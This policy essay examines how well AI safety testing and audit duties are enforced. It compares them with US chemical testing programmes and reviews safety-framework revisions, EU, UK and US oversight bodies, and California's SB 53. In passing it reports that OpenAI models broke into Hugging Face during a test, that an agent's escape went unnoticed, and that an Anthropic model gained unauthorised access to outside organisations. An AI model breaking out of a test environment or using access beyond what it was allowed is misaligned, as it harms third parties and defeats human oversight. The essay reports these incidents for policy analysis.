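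Several AI developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, which puts them in the more promising group. But surveillance was light, and Zhu's study of framework revisions found that developers have since weakened many of their commitments. Short and Toffel's results also cast doubt on the EU's offer to make fewer information requests of developers that sign the Code of Practice. The results suggest that volunteers keep their promises better when someone is watching, even though they may well deserve more trust. The offer also gives developers that plan to comply only on paper a reason to sign.

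### Developers' own reasons to test

A critic could object that AI developers test their models without being forced to. Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4 led it to add safeguards in May 2025, before the EU and California duties applied, when F was effectively zero. L must have been larger than the cost of those tests, perhaps because of customers, staff who cared about the risk, fear of lawsuits or the founders' convictions. If L is always that large, a regulator's lack of reviewers does little harm.

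L is largest when a failure would come soon, be easy to trace and damage the developer itself. OpenAI had such a failure in July 2026, when two of its models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the company later paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI also asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. The embarrassment evidently raised OpenAI's estimate of L, which suggests that the earlier estimate was too low.

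For a rare catastrophe, L can be very small even if the developer is perfectly rational. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and that a real evaluation would halve that chance. The evaluation is worth $5 million to society, well above its extra cost of $2 million. But a developer worth $1 billion would go bankrupt before it could lose more than that, so the evaluation is worth only $50,000 to the developer's owners. A richer company has more to lose, so L should be greater for the largest developers, at least for harms that a court could trace to them.

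L also varies between tests. Customers notice when a model leaks their data or writes faulty code, so a developer has good commercial reasons to look for those problems. Customers are unlikely to notice a weak test of whether the model can help someone build biological weapons. A developer can therefore have a large and sincere evaluation team that does little work on the risks the law covers.

Competition further reduces the advantage of testing, mainly by making delay expensive. OpenAI said that its new safeguards for training and evaluation had required "substantial engineering work", caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. If a new model would add 5 percent to the sales of the developer with a turnover of €30 billion, each week of delay costs it about €29 million. That raises the extra cost of a real evaluation from €2 million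 to about €31 million. With four reviewers, the developer would then have to expect a nearly 70 percent chance of a full EU fine after detection for testing to be cheaper. With 36 reviewers, about 8 percent would be enough. A developer that can test while it prepares the release avoids most of the cost of delay, unless the test finds a problem.

The chance of finding a danger is itself a reason for a developer to avoid a real evaluation. The danger may take months to fix, and the evaluation leaves a record that the developer knew about it. An evaluation done only on paper doesn't reveal any dangers. They exist either way, but a manager with a launch date may care more about avoiding the delay and the record.

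A company that holds back a model to finish its tests can lose less ground if the rules make its rivals do the same. This may be part of why OpenAI wanted stricter rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes a less flattering explanation from Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems. Kimura argued that the extra expense could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he allowed that the safeguards might also be necessary. SB 53's main duties fall only on large developers, so start-ups would face that expense only if California extended the requirements to them.

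Both motives depend on whether anyone reads the rivals' filings. If nobody does, a careless developer pays only for the report and releases its model before a careful rival, which pays for the evaluation and is delayed by it.

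## Testing duties that stalled: industrial chemicals, hormone disruptors and chemical plants

A testing duty can fail because nobody reads the filings, but it can also fail before any company files anything. Two American programmes for dangerous chemicals failed in this second way, because for years the regulator ordered very few tests. In a third programme, companies filed thousands of security plans, and for years the government approved almost none of them. The three programmes had very different budgets, so comparing them helps show how much of the trouble was due to money.

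### The Toxic Substances Control Act before 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the job of finding out which industrial chemicals were dangerous and the power to restrict them. Congress had started debating such a law in 1971. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, industry and environmental groups both opposed it, and it passed only after several compromises, at the end of an election-year session.

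When the agency began reviewing new chemicals in 1979, some 62,000 were already on the market. Their makers did not have to supply data on how toxic they were. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* explains that the EPA had to demonstrate certain risks before it could ask for such data. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2005) notes that information on production and exposure could also justify an order. But evidence of risk was often what the tests were supposed to provide, so the agency had most trouble ordering tests on the chemicals it knew least about. (The EU's later chemicals law puts the burden on companies instead.)

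After 14 years, the EPA and the committee that advised it on testing had chosen less than 1 percent of the chemicals for tests. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that the agency had complete test data for only six chemicals and hadn't finished assessing those. GAO reported in 2006 that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. By then, the agency had restricted only five substances or groups of substances under its main power to do so.

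GAO's auditors mostly blamed the law. Their 1994 report, *Toxic Substances Control Act*, concluded that the law's standards were so high that they usually discouraged the EPA from acting. In 1991, a federal court had thrown out most of the agency's ban on asbestos. But the EPA had also chosen in the late 1970s to concentrate on building an inventory of chemicals and a system for reviewing new ones, and regulating the old ones "was simply not a priority", according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

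New chemicals got more attention, though not much more testing. Companies had to notify the EPA 90 days before producing one, and could then go ahead unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted. GAO reported in 2005 that companies didn't have to test new chemicals before this review and generally didn't.

Under a voluntary programme, companies agreed to give the EPA test data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in large volumes, many times the number the agency had covered with compulsory tests. But there were over 200 other high-volume chemicals for which the industry had still not agreed to provide data, and the EPA could not easily force it to. The federal AI testing centre has the same weakness because it also depends on companies' consent.

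### After the 2016 reform

Congress rewrote TSCA in June 2016. The new law is named for Senator Frank Lautenberg, who had introduced reform bills in five consecutive Congresses by 2012, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished and What Comes Next*. The law set deadlines for evaluating chemicals already in use, starting with ten that included asbestos. It also barred companies from making a new chemical until the EPA had decided whether it posed a risk. The agency had previously made formal decisions on about 20 percent of new submissions and now had to decide on all of them, roughly a fivefold increase in work.

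Funding did not grow to match. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) reports that, by the EPA's account, appropriations for the programme stayed fairly level for six years. The law allowed the agency to recover up to a quarter of its costs in fees, but its first fee rule brought in only about 13 percent of estimated costs, and the EPA called that estimate "artificially low". In fiscal 2022 the toxics office had 305 staff and estimated that it needed 374. In June 2022 its new-chemicals division had two human health assessors, whose work is critical to completing a review.

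The EPA defined the scope of its evaluations of the first ten existing chemicals on time, but met only one of the later deadlines. From 2017 to 2022, it typically finished less than 10 percent of new-chemical reviews within the 90 days allowed, and most took more than six months.

By its own count, though, the EPA was rarely late. A company can voluntarily suspend the 90-day clock, and the agency had obtained suspensions in almost every case. When it checked six years of records, it found 22 decisions that had overrun, probably because of data-entry errors. Anyone who checked only whether the EPA met the statutory deadline would have found almost perfect compliance.

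A shortage of 69 people out of 374, or 18 percent, can make nine reviews in ten late because backlogs accumulate. If 100 cases arrive each year and the staff can finish 82, then 90 are waiting after five years, which is more than a year's work. A new case joining that queue will miss a 90-day deadline by a wide margin, even though the office finishes about four-fifths of the cases it receives. Hiring the missing staff at that point would only stop the queue from growing.

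GAO did not attribute the delays to staffing alone. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reports that GAO sided with chemical manufacturers and blamed the lack of a standardised review process. The EPA had by then drafted a plan to improve the programme, but GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* notes that the plan did not identify the resources the agency would need, even though the agency gives lack of resources as its main reason for the delays. Manufacturers also caused some of the delay by sending in missing information late, which forced staff to redo risk assessments and could add months to a review.

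Policy changes also caused delays. In 2021 the EPA reopened its evaluations of the first ten existing chemicals. It stopped assuming that workers always wear protective equipment, which changed some of its conclusions on eight of the ten. It also began judging each chemical as a whole instead of one use at a time. Officials defended these changes as a way to avoid losing in court later. A more recent proposal would return to judging each use separately, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*.

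Ten years after the reform, the EPA's new-chemical reviews still routinely overrun the 90-day limit, Bloomberg Law's *EPA, Industry Seek Ways to Speed Chemicals Reviews, Regulations* (2026) reports. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) says that staffing has not kept pace with the added work. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it had cut its total workforce by nearly 23 percent. The toxics office apparently avoided the early cuts, but Bergeson & Campbell report that each of its divisions lost its director, its deputy director or both that year.

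As of June 2026, the EPA had not issued an order under TSCA's main testing provision since October 2024. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) says new orders are unlikely until the agency receives existing studies on its latest priority chemicals, and companies now have until 2027 to report those studies. The delays have also started to create problems for industry. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reported that the EPA had missed a deadline it needed to meet to keep states from regulating more than a dozen chemicals.

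### Pesticides and hormones

In 1996 Congress required the EPA to test all pesticide chemicals for effects on human hormones. Chemicals that mimic, block or otherwise disrupt hormones are called endocrine disruptors, and even small hormonal disturbances during pregnancy can do lasting harm. In 1998 the EPA set up the two-stage Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program. Tier 1 tests screen for signs that a chemical can interact with the oestrogen, androgen or thyroid systems. Tier 2 tests show whether it does damage, and at what dose. Manufacturers carry out the tests when the EPA orders them to, so the agency mainly has to choose the chemicals, issue the orders and assess the results.

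The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021) is the main account of what happened. In 24 years, the agency had ordered Tier 1 tests on 52 chemicals, equal to about 4 percent of the 1,315 pesticides registered in 2020. In 2015, its scientists recommended Tier 2 tests for 18 of the 52. By early 2021, the agency had ordered Tier 2 human health tests on two of those 18 and had not received the data.

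To speed up testing, a House committee had told the EPA to publish a second list of chemicals by October 2010 and to issue 25 test orders a year from it. The agency published the list in June 2013 and had still ordered no tests from it by 2021. Even at 25 orders a year, covering the remaining pesticides that Congress required the EPA to test would have taken about 50 years. Meanwhile, the number of registered pesticides had grown by 48 percent since 1999.

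A lack of money explains little of this. The programme had $7.5 million in fiscal 2021 but only about four full-time staff, and the agency's budget officials thought the money could support at least seven. One employee told the inspectors that previous leaders had instructed staff to treat the programme as if it had been cut from the budget, although Congress was still funding it.

Those leaders also changed the method for interpreting Tier 1 results after seeing the results. They had staff reassess the 17 pesticides that the agency's scientists had recommended for further wildlife tests, but not the 35 that the scientists had recommended for no further tests. The draft reassessment proposed that none of the 17 needed the wildlife tests. Because the reassessment covered only pesticides already recommended for tests, it could cancel tests but not add any, and the inspectors warned that it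 could look biased.

In an earlier audit, in 2011, the inspectors found that the EPA had not yet determined whether any chemical was an endocrine disruptor. They recommended a management plan, performance measures and annual reviews. The agency agreed and produced a plan in 2014, but never published another. Ten years after the audit, nobody the inspectors interviewed could produce a record of an annual review. After the 2021 audit, the EPA gave itself until September 2025 to order the tests on the second list or explain why it no longer needed them.

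The science caused some of the delay. The agency didn't produce its first list of chemicals until 2009, more than a decade after the law passed. Three years later it began moving towards computer models and automated laboratory tests, which were expected to be faster and cheaper and to use fewer animals. Regulators can put off using an existing method because they expect a better one, and AI evaluators, whose methods change every few months, could put off a difficult test for the same reason. The public also had some protection outside the programme. Between 1999 and 2009, the EPA used its ordinary pesticide reviews to regulate 79 pesticides because of their hormonal effects.

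### Security plans for chemical plants

Of the three programmes, the chemical plant programme is the closest parallel to managing catastrophic risk from AI. It addressed deliberate attacks that nobody had yet carried out and that could kill very large numbers of people, and it relied on the government to judge safety plans that companies wrote for themselves.

Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to write the rules, an official told a House committee (Spaulding, 2012). The department issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. A site that held at least a set amount of any of 322 listed chemicals had to report its stocks, and the department sorted the high-risk sites into four tiers. Each high-risk site then assessed its vulnerabilities and wrote a plan to meet 18 standards, on matters from fences to cyber security. The department would review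 the plan, visit the site, approve the plan if it was adequate, and return later to check that the site was following it.

CFATS was well funded. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) puts its resources at about $442 million for fiscal years 2007 to 2012, with 242 authorised posts by the end. That averages $74 million a year, about ten times the hormone programme's budget in 2021. Yet at a U.S. House hearing in March 2012, the chairman complained that companies had submitted 4,200 security plans and the department had not given final approval to any.

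The programme's director had described the problems in an internal memo that leaked in December 2011. The department had hired people without the right skills and had no adequate training for inspectors. It had given reviewers no guidance on what made a plan good enough, so they treated the 18 broad standards as detailed requirements. The law was meant to let companies choose their own security measures. For a while, specialists reviewed each plan one after another, then passed it to a single quality reviewer, who became a bottleneck for thousands of plans.

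In fiscal 2012, field staff still held 2,697 meetings with companies and other officials and carried out 18 of the inspections required before approval.

In July 2012 the department reorganised its reviews so that teams of specialists examined different parts of a plan at the same time, sent weak plans back as soon as they found a problem, and let inspections go ahead while some questions were still open. By December the department had approved 18 plans, with conditions. It expected to reach 30 to 40 a month. GAO calculated that at that rate the remaining 3,120 plans would take another seven to nine years to review, not counting about 900 sites that did not yet have a final tier.

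The department started with the most dangerous sites, which limited the harm from the delay. By April 2014 it had approved plans for 100 of the 110 sites in the top tier and 211 of the 336 in the second, according to figures in Chemical Facility Security News (2014), a specialist blog. The Congressional Research Service (2014) counted 900 approved plans that December. That is about 37 a month over two years, well within the department's predicted range. A few months later, the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (2015) warned that the first sites would probably be due for reinspection before the last ones had been approved.

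By July 2015, GAO found that the department had generally corrected the earlier problems, as Chemical Facility Security News (2015) reported, but had not dealt with errors in some of the data that companies submitted. Inspectors found problems that reading the plans would have missed, such as intrusion detection systems that nobody monitored. The department said that sites had increased their security measures by almost 60 percent under the programme, a figure that Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* repeats. That figure counts security measures, and a later GAO review, which HSToday summarised, found that the department had not yet measured how much they reduced vulnerability.

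### The end of CFATS

CFATS depended on Congress renewing its legal authority. On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but the matching Senate bill did not advance, according to 3E, a chemical compliance company. The authority expired on 28 July. Even the chemical industry's main trade association wanted the programme to continue, perhaps because its members had already paid for the security measures and liked having the same rules for everyone.

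By then the programme was run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is separate from the federal AI testing centre). CISA could no longer require sites to report chemicals or follow their plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*. Its roughly 100 inspectors were still employed and moved to a voluntary programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. For a time the government had trained staff but no duty for them to enforce, the reverse of an unfunded mandate.

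GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, found that active CISA personnel supporting chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal 2024 to 52 in fiscal 2025. Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026) noted that the president's budget for fiscal 2026 had proposed cutting $40 million and 178 posts and ending the voluntary programme too.

When CFATS ended, so did its checks of about 500,000 people with access to dangerous chemicals against the government's terrorist watchlist, which had cost about $500,000 a year. Companies cannot run these checks themselves because they have no access to the list. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer the checks voluntarily, and CISA disagreed. As of June 2026, CISA had not assessed how ending CFATS had affected security at the roughly 3,200 sites the program used to cover. When GAO asked for the old inspection data, CISA no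 longer had them in a form that GAO could readily review.

### Silence, and filings nobody used

Most of these failures were omissions or delays, and few were false assurances that something was safe. Chemicals stayed on sale without tests, and security plans waited in a queue. A missing result at least correctly shows that a chemical hasn't been tested, but hardly anyone notices when one chemical among 62,000 has no result. The public learned the scale of the problem mainly because auditors counted the gaps.

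Whether a delay attracts attention depends a lot on whether companies can start selling before the review is done. Before 2016, a new chemical could go on sale if the EPA did nothing for 90 days, so a shortage of reviewers meant lighter checks and no complaints from companies. Since 2016, companies have had to wait for the EPA's decision, and manufacturers have complained loudly about the backlog. AI developers in California and the EU don't have to wait for a review, so a staff shortage there would look more like the EPA's before 2016.

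Paper compliance did develop where the government collected documents it could not read or did not use. TSCA requires companies to tell the EPA when they obtain information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk. About 3,000 of these notices piled up before an EPA team processed them and flagged 920 as high interest. The companies had done what the law required, so the failure was entirely the government's. California's Office of Emergency Services could end up in the same position with AI developers' reports if its few specialists fall behind.

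One trade association told GAO that completing the forms CFATS required took more than 200 hours, and another described a member's security plan that ran to nearly 300 pages. The paperwork included each site's assessment of its own vulnerabilities. The department never validated these assessments and noticed that companies tended to overstate or understate their weaknesses, so it ignored the assessments when it ranked the sites and treated every site as equally vulnerable. Officials still saw some value in the assessments because they made companies think about their weaknesses before writing a plan, which may well be true, though nobody measured that benefit.

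### How far money explains the failures

Agencies that miss deadlines have an incentive to blame their budgets, while auditors who review management usually find problems with it. Comparing the programmes helps guard against both biases.

Money was probably not the main obstacle to testing under the original TSCA. More staff could have prepared more cases, but each case would have faced the same burden of proof. After 2016 the EPA had stronger powers and still fell behind, so this later period offers the best case for blaming a lack of staff. But policy reversals and the lack of a standard process also contributed, and the record does not show how much each factor mattered.

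The hormone programme stalled mainly because the people in charge did not want to run it. They left money for staff unspent, so more funding would probably have led to few extra tests. Congress could have made inaction harder, for example by setting deadlines that outsiders could enforce in court, as it did for air pollutants.

CFATS is the clearest evidence that money is not enough. Its field staff grew from about 30 before fiscal 2009 to more than 100, but approvals started only after the department reorganised its reviews. The recovery also depended on the larger staff, who were needed to inspect hundreds of plants. By 2023 the programme had money, experienced staff and the support of the companies it regulated, but it lapsed that year because the Senate didn't act.

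The early CFATS reviewers are a worrying precedent for AI offices that are about to hire. They had 18 written standards, and much of what they judged was physical, such as fences and locks, yet the programme took five years to approve its first plan. Reviewers of an AI developer's safety framework have no agreed level of acceptable risk to judge it against. An office that recruits quickly, before it has worked out what an adequate framework looks like, could also spend its first few budgets before approving one.

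## How AI evaluation and audit duties have fared so far

AI law has a much shorter record than chemical law. The oldest duties to document or audit AI systems date from about 2019, and by December 2026 no regulator had been able to enforce a duty aimed at catastrophic risk for as long as a year. The cases are still worth examining one by one, because scarce resources, vague drafting and politics can all leave the same gap in the record but need different remedies.

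### Federal agencies that did not list their own AI

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, looked for public evidence that agencies had met each requirement of two executive orders and a statute, the AI in Government Act. They found it for fewer than 40 percent of the 45 requirements. They also checked up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half, including some that demonstrably used machine learning, had not published the inventory of AI uses that one of the orders required.

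The 40 percent figure may be too low, because an agency can carry out a task without posting proof of it. That doesn't apply to the inventories, since publishing them was the task. Lawrence, Cui and Ho attribute the gaps to weak capacity in government, but low priority probably explains as much as a lack of staff. Listing an agency's own software takes few resources, and both orders came from President Trump's first term, while the researchers checked compliance under President Biden.

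### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI tools. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must have it independently audited every year for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

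The study's audit rate of below 5 percent doesn't establish that employers widely broke the law. The law applies only if the software replaces or substantially assists a human decision. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool counts only if its score is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or is used to overrule people's conclusions. Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies and doesn't have to tell anyone if it concludes that the tool doesn't. A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer broke the law, fell outside it or used no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits showed results above 0.8, a common threshold for fair selection rates, perhaps because employers with worse results had found a reason not to publish.

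The State Comptroller's December 2025 audit examined the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mostly on complaints and received two in two years. City helpline operators misrouted three-quarters of the auditors' test complaint calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

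The department missed things that other officials could find, which suggests a lack of skill or interest. The larger problem was the law's vague drafting, which would have made the job hard even for excellent inspectors. Nobody can tell from a website how much weight an employer gives to a score, and the law created no register of employers that use these tools.

### What developers' safety frameworks commit them to

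The laws on catastrophic risk also rely heavily on the regulated companies, which write their own safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

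These low marks partly reflect how the frameworks were scored. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit, and took their criteria from a scheme that people at SaferAI had helped develop. They also scored what each document promises, so a developer with thorough tests but a thin framework would do badly. An imaginary developer that had copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent. This figure is more telling because at least one developer had already accepted each of those practices.

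The gap between the median score and this imaginary developer's was widest for governance (20 percent against 75) and narrowest for risk analysis (17 against 39). Nobody yet knows how to do some of the risk analysis well, but involving internal auditors requires no new science, and seven of the twelve developers still scored zero on it. These companies can afford to hire auditors, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain those scores.

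Vague wording in a developer's framework becomes a problem when the framework is a legal standard. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe". For drastic steps such as pausing development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider". SB 53 can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but a commitment only to consider a step is very hard to break. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, which would allow all developers to become less careful together.

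### Commitments that change without notice

Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. Zhu collected every available public version of twelve developers' frameworks and coded 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the developer. Zhu then checked whether readers could learn from the developer's own account of the revision alone, such as a changelog or blog post, that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

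Eight of the revisions had a published account, and those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. On the strict standard, the accounts failed to identify 64 percent of the changes. On the lenient standard, which gives credit for mentioning the general type of commitment that changed, they missed 30 percent. For about a third of the changes, then, the accounts mentioned the type of commitment but did not identify the change itself. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

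Some of the unannounced changes are important. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020–2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", while the company described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement. OpenAI turned a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access into a discretionary clause, and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog. Anthropic dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, in a revision with 86 material changes.

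The finding that 75 percent of changes weakened or removed a commitment covers only commitments that already existed. Developers also added 173 new ones. Counting these, additions and strengthenings (about 250) slightly outnumber weakenings and removals (230), so the frameworks did not simply shrink. However, a third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta, and a new promise to publish something may not make up for a lost limit.

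On the strict standard, developers' accounts missed 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict this difference, but Zhu doesn't infer any intent to conceal, since the people who write changelogs may just be proud of the new parts.

Zhu was the only human coder. Claude models, made by one of the developers under study, helped with the first pass and did all the independent recoding. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu's codes on whether a developer had announced a change. Agreement was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced". The two models' strict rates on that sample were 52 and 55 percent, compared with Zhu's 58. The exact figure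 of 64 percent is therefore uncertain, but the general finding held when other Claude models did the coding.

The main problem is again how the rules are drafted. California's SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A few general paragraphs can satisfy either rule. The strict rate was 60 percent for revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent afterwards, but there were too few revisions to show whether the law had any effect.

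A marked-up copy showing every edit would solve most of the problem. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions, but not for the one with 86 changes. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. This would add one sentence to the law and require very little public money, but someone would still have to read the list.

### The first complaint under California's law

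A month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a newly released coding model and the first that OpenAI had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and OpenAI had released the model without them.

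OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework requires those safeguards only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work.

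Whether or not OpenAI broke the rule, the company wrote it, interpreted it, and announced the interpretation together with the product it applied to. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The law only requires a developer to choose a safety plan, follow it or change it openly, and tell the truth about it.

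The Attorney General's office, which would have to bring a case, told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors have good reasons for this policy, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the office is investigating. More lawyers might speed up a case, but they would still have to persuade a court of their reading of an ambiguous sentence, and then prove a fact about autonomy that OpenAI itself can only estimate.

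After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, officials in other states turned to older laws. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes and demanded that it preserve its records. California's attorney general did not sign the letter. One advantage of using older laws is that each state already has people who know how to enforce them.

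However, the letter also told OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to carry out complex attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. That was understandable after such a break-in, but these evaluations measure how dangerous a model's hacking ability is. European law requires developers to assess the risk of cyber offence, so OpenAI could not easily have complied with both the letter and the law.

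The letter also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. OpenAI did not notice its agent's escape until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. So a developer can also have too few people to review its tests, even if it has the money to hire more.

### The AI Office's first four months

The EU's AI Office has done more with its new powers than one might expect from a unit of about 40 people. The Commission's rules on how it will evaluate models, obtain access to them and appoint outside experts took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Two weeks later, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*,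 counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* shows that many of the questions were about copyright, so the number of requests is not a count of safety inquiries. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions on their Article 55 duties, Mätzler reports, and the Office opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

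One of Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given the Office documents about their incidents, but that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. This is the most encouraging detail, because it shows that the Office does more than collect documents. According to Uuk, the Commission went back to both companies in November to ask how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

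So far, though, the Office has mostly asked for more documents. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper" and that the Commission could even recall a model. In late November, campaigners were still urging the Office to move from requests to evaluations and fines. The Office has also invited experts to a workshop on one form of evaluation for models with systemic risk, which suggests it is still working out its methods. After only four months, it is too early to call any of this a failure.

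Vague wording in the Act may delay the Office's best-known case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes such tests. The exemption seems to fit the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in better than it fits Sol, which was already on the market. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest before a model's release, when its developer knows the least about it, and hiring more staff wouldn't change that.

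Officials and politicians also disagree about how well the reporting worked. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI for the European Parliament, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public, according to a report carried by Euronext. Both accounts can be true, since companies can report to the Commission confidentially without informing Parliament.

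### Getting hold of the models

A public body can't test a model it can't run. In the spring of 2026, before its powers took effect, the Commission wanted access to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had offered access to its own new model unprompted, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced less progress. At the end of May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). In July, the AI Office and its outside evaluators were still having trouble getting access to Mythos and some other models.

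Anthropic's reluctance was only part of the difficulty. The company offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reports. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US export order then shut down some versions of Mythos and cut ENISA off, while some early private testers, including the network company Cisco, kept their access. More EU funding could not have prevented this. A Commission spokesman promised that the EU would obtain access "if needed" once its powers began in August, IAPP reports. Those powers do not bind the US government, so a developer that the EU ordered to give access and the US ordered to withhold it would have to disobey one of them.

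Britain's AI Security Institute is better staffed but has no legal right to see a model. In early September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models.

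The institute did later get access, at least from OpenAI. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports cyber tests of both models with their safeguards off. Testers normally need the developer's help to turn safeguards off. OpenAI had already released both models by then, so the published results came too late to inform a public debate about whether it should. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill may also hesitate to publish something that would make the next developer refuse access.

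### The American centre stops publishing

CAISSI has problems besides money. ABC News reports that in April 2026 a new director lost the job within days of getting it. The next one resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the parent institute has also been acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

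Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre, although the centre is supposed to test OpenAI's models.

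The optimists could be right about the budget, since a president who considers the centre useful is more likely to ask Congress to fund it, and it has had little success as an obscure part of the Commerce Department. But the EPA's hormone-testing programme had money that its leaders chose not to spend, and a testing centre with a bigger budget but no freedom to publish could end up in much the same state. The White House would at least see the results, but they would do little for anyone outside who has to decide whether to trust a model.

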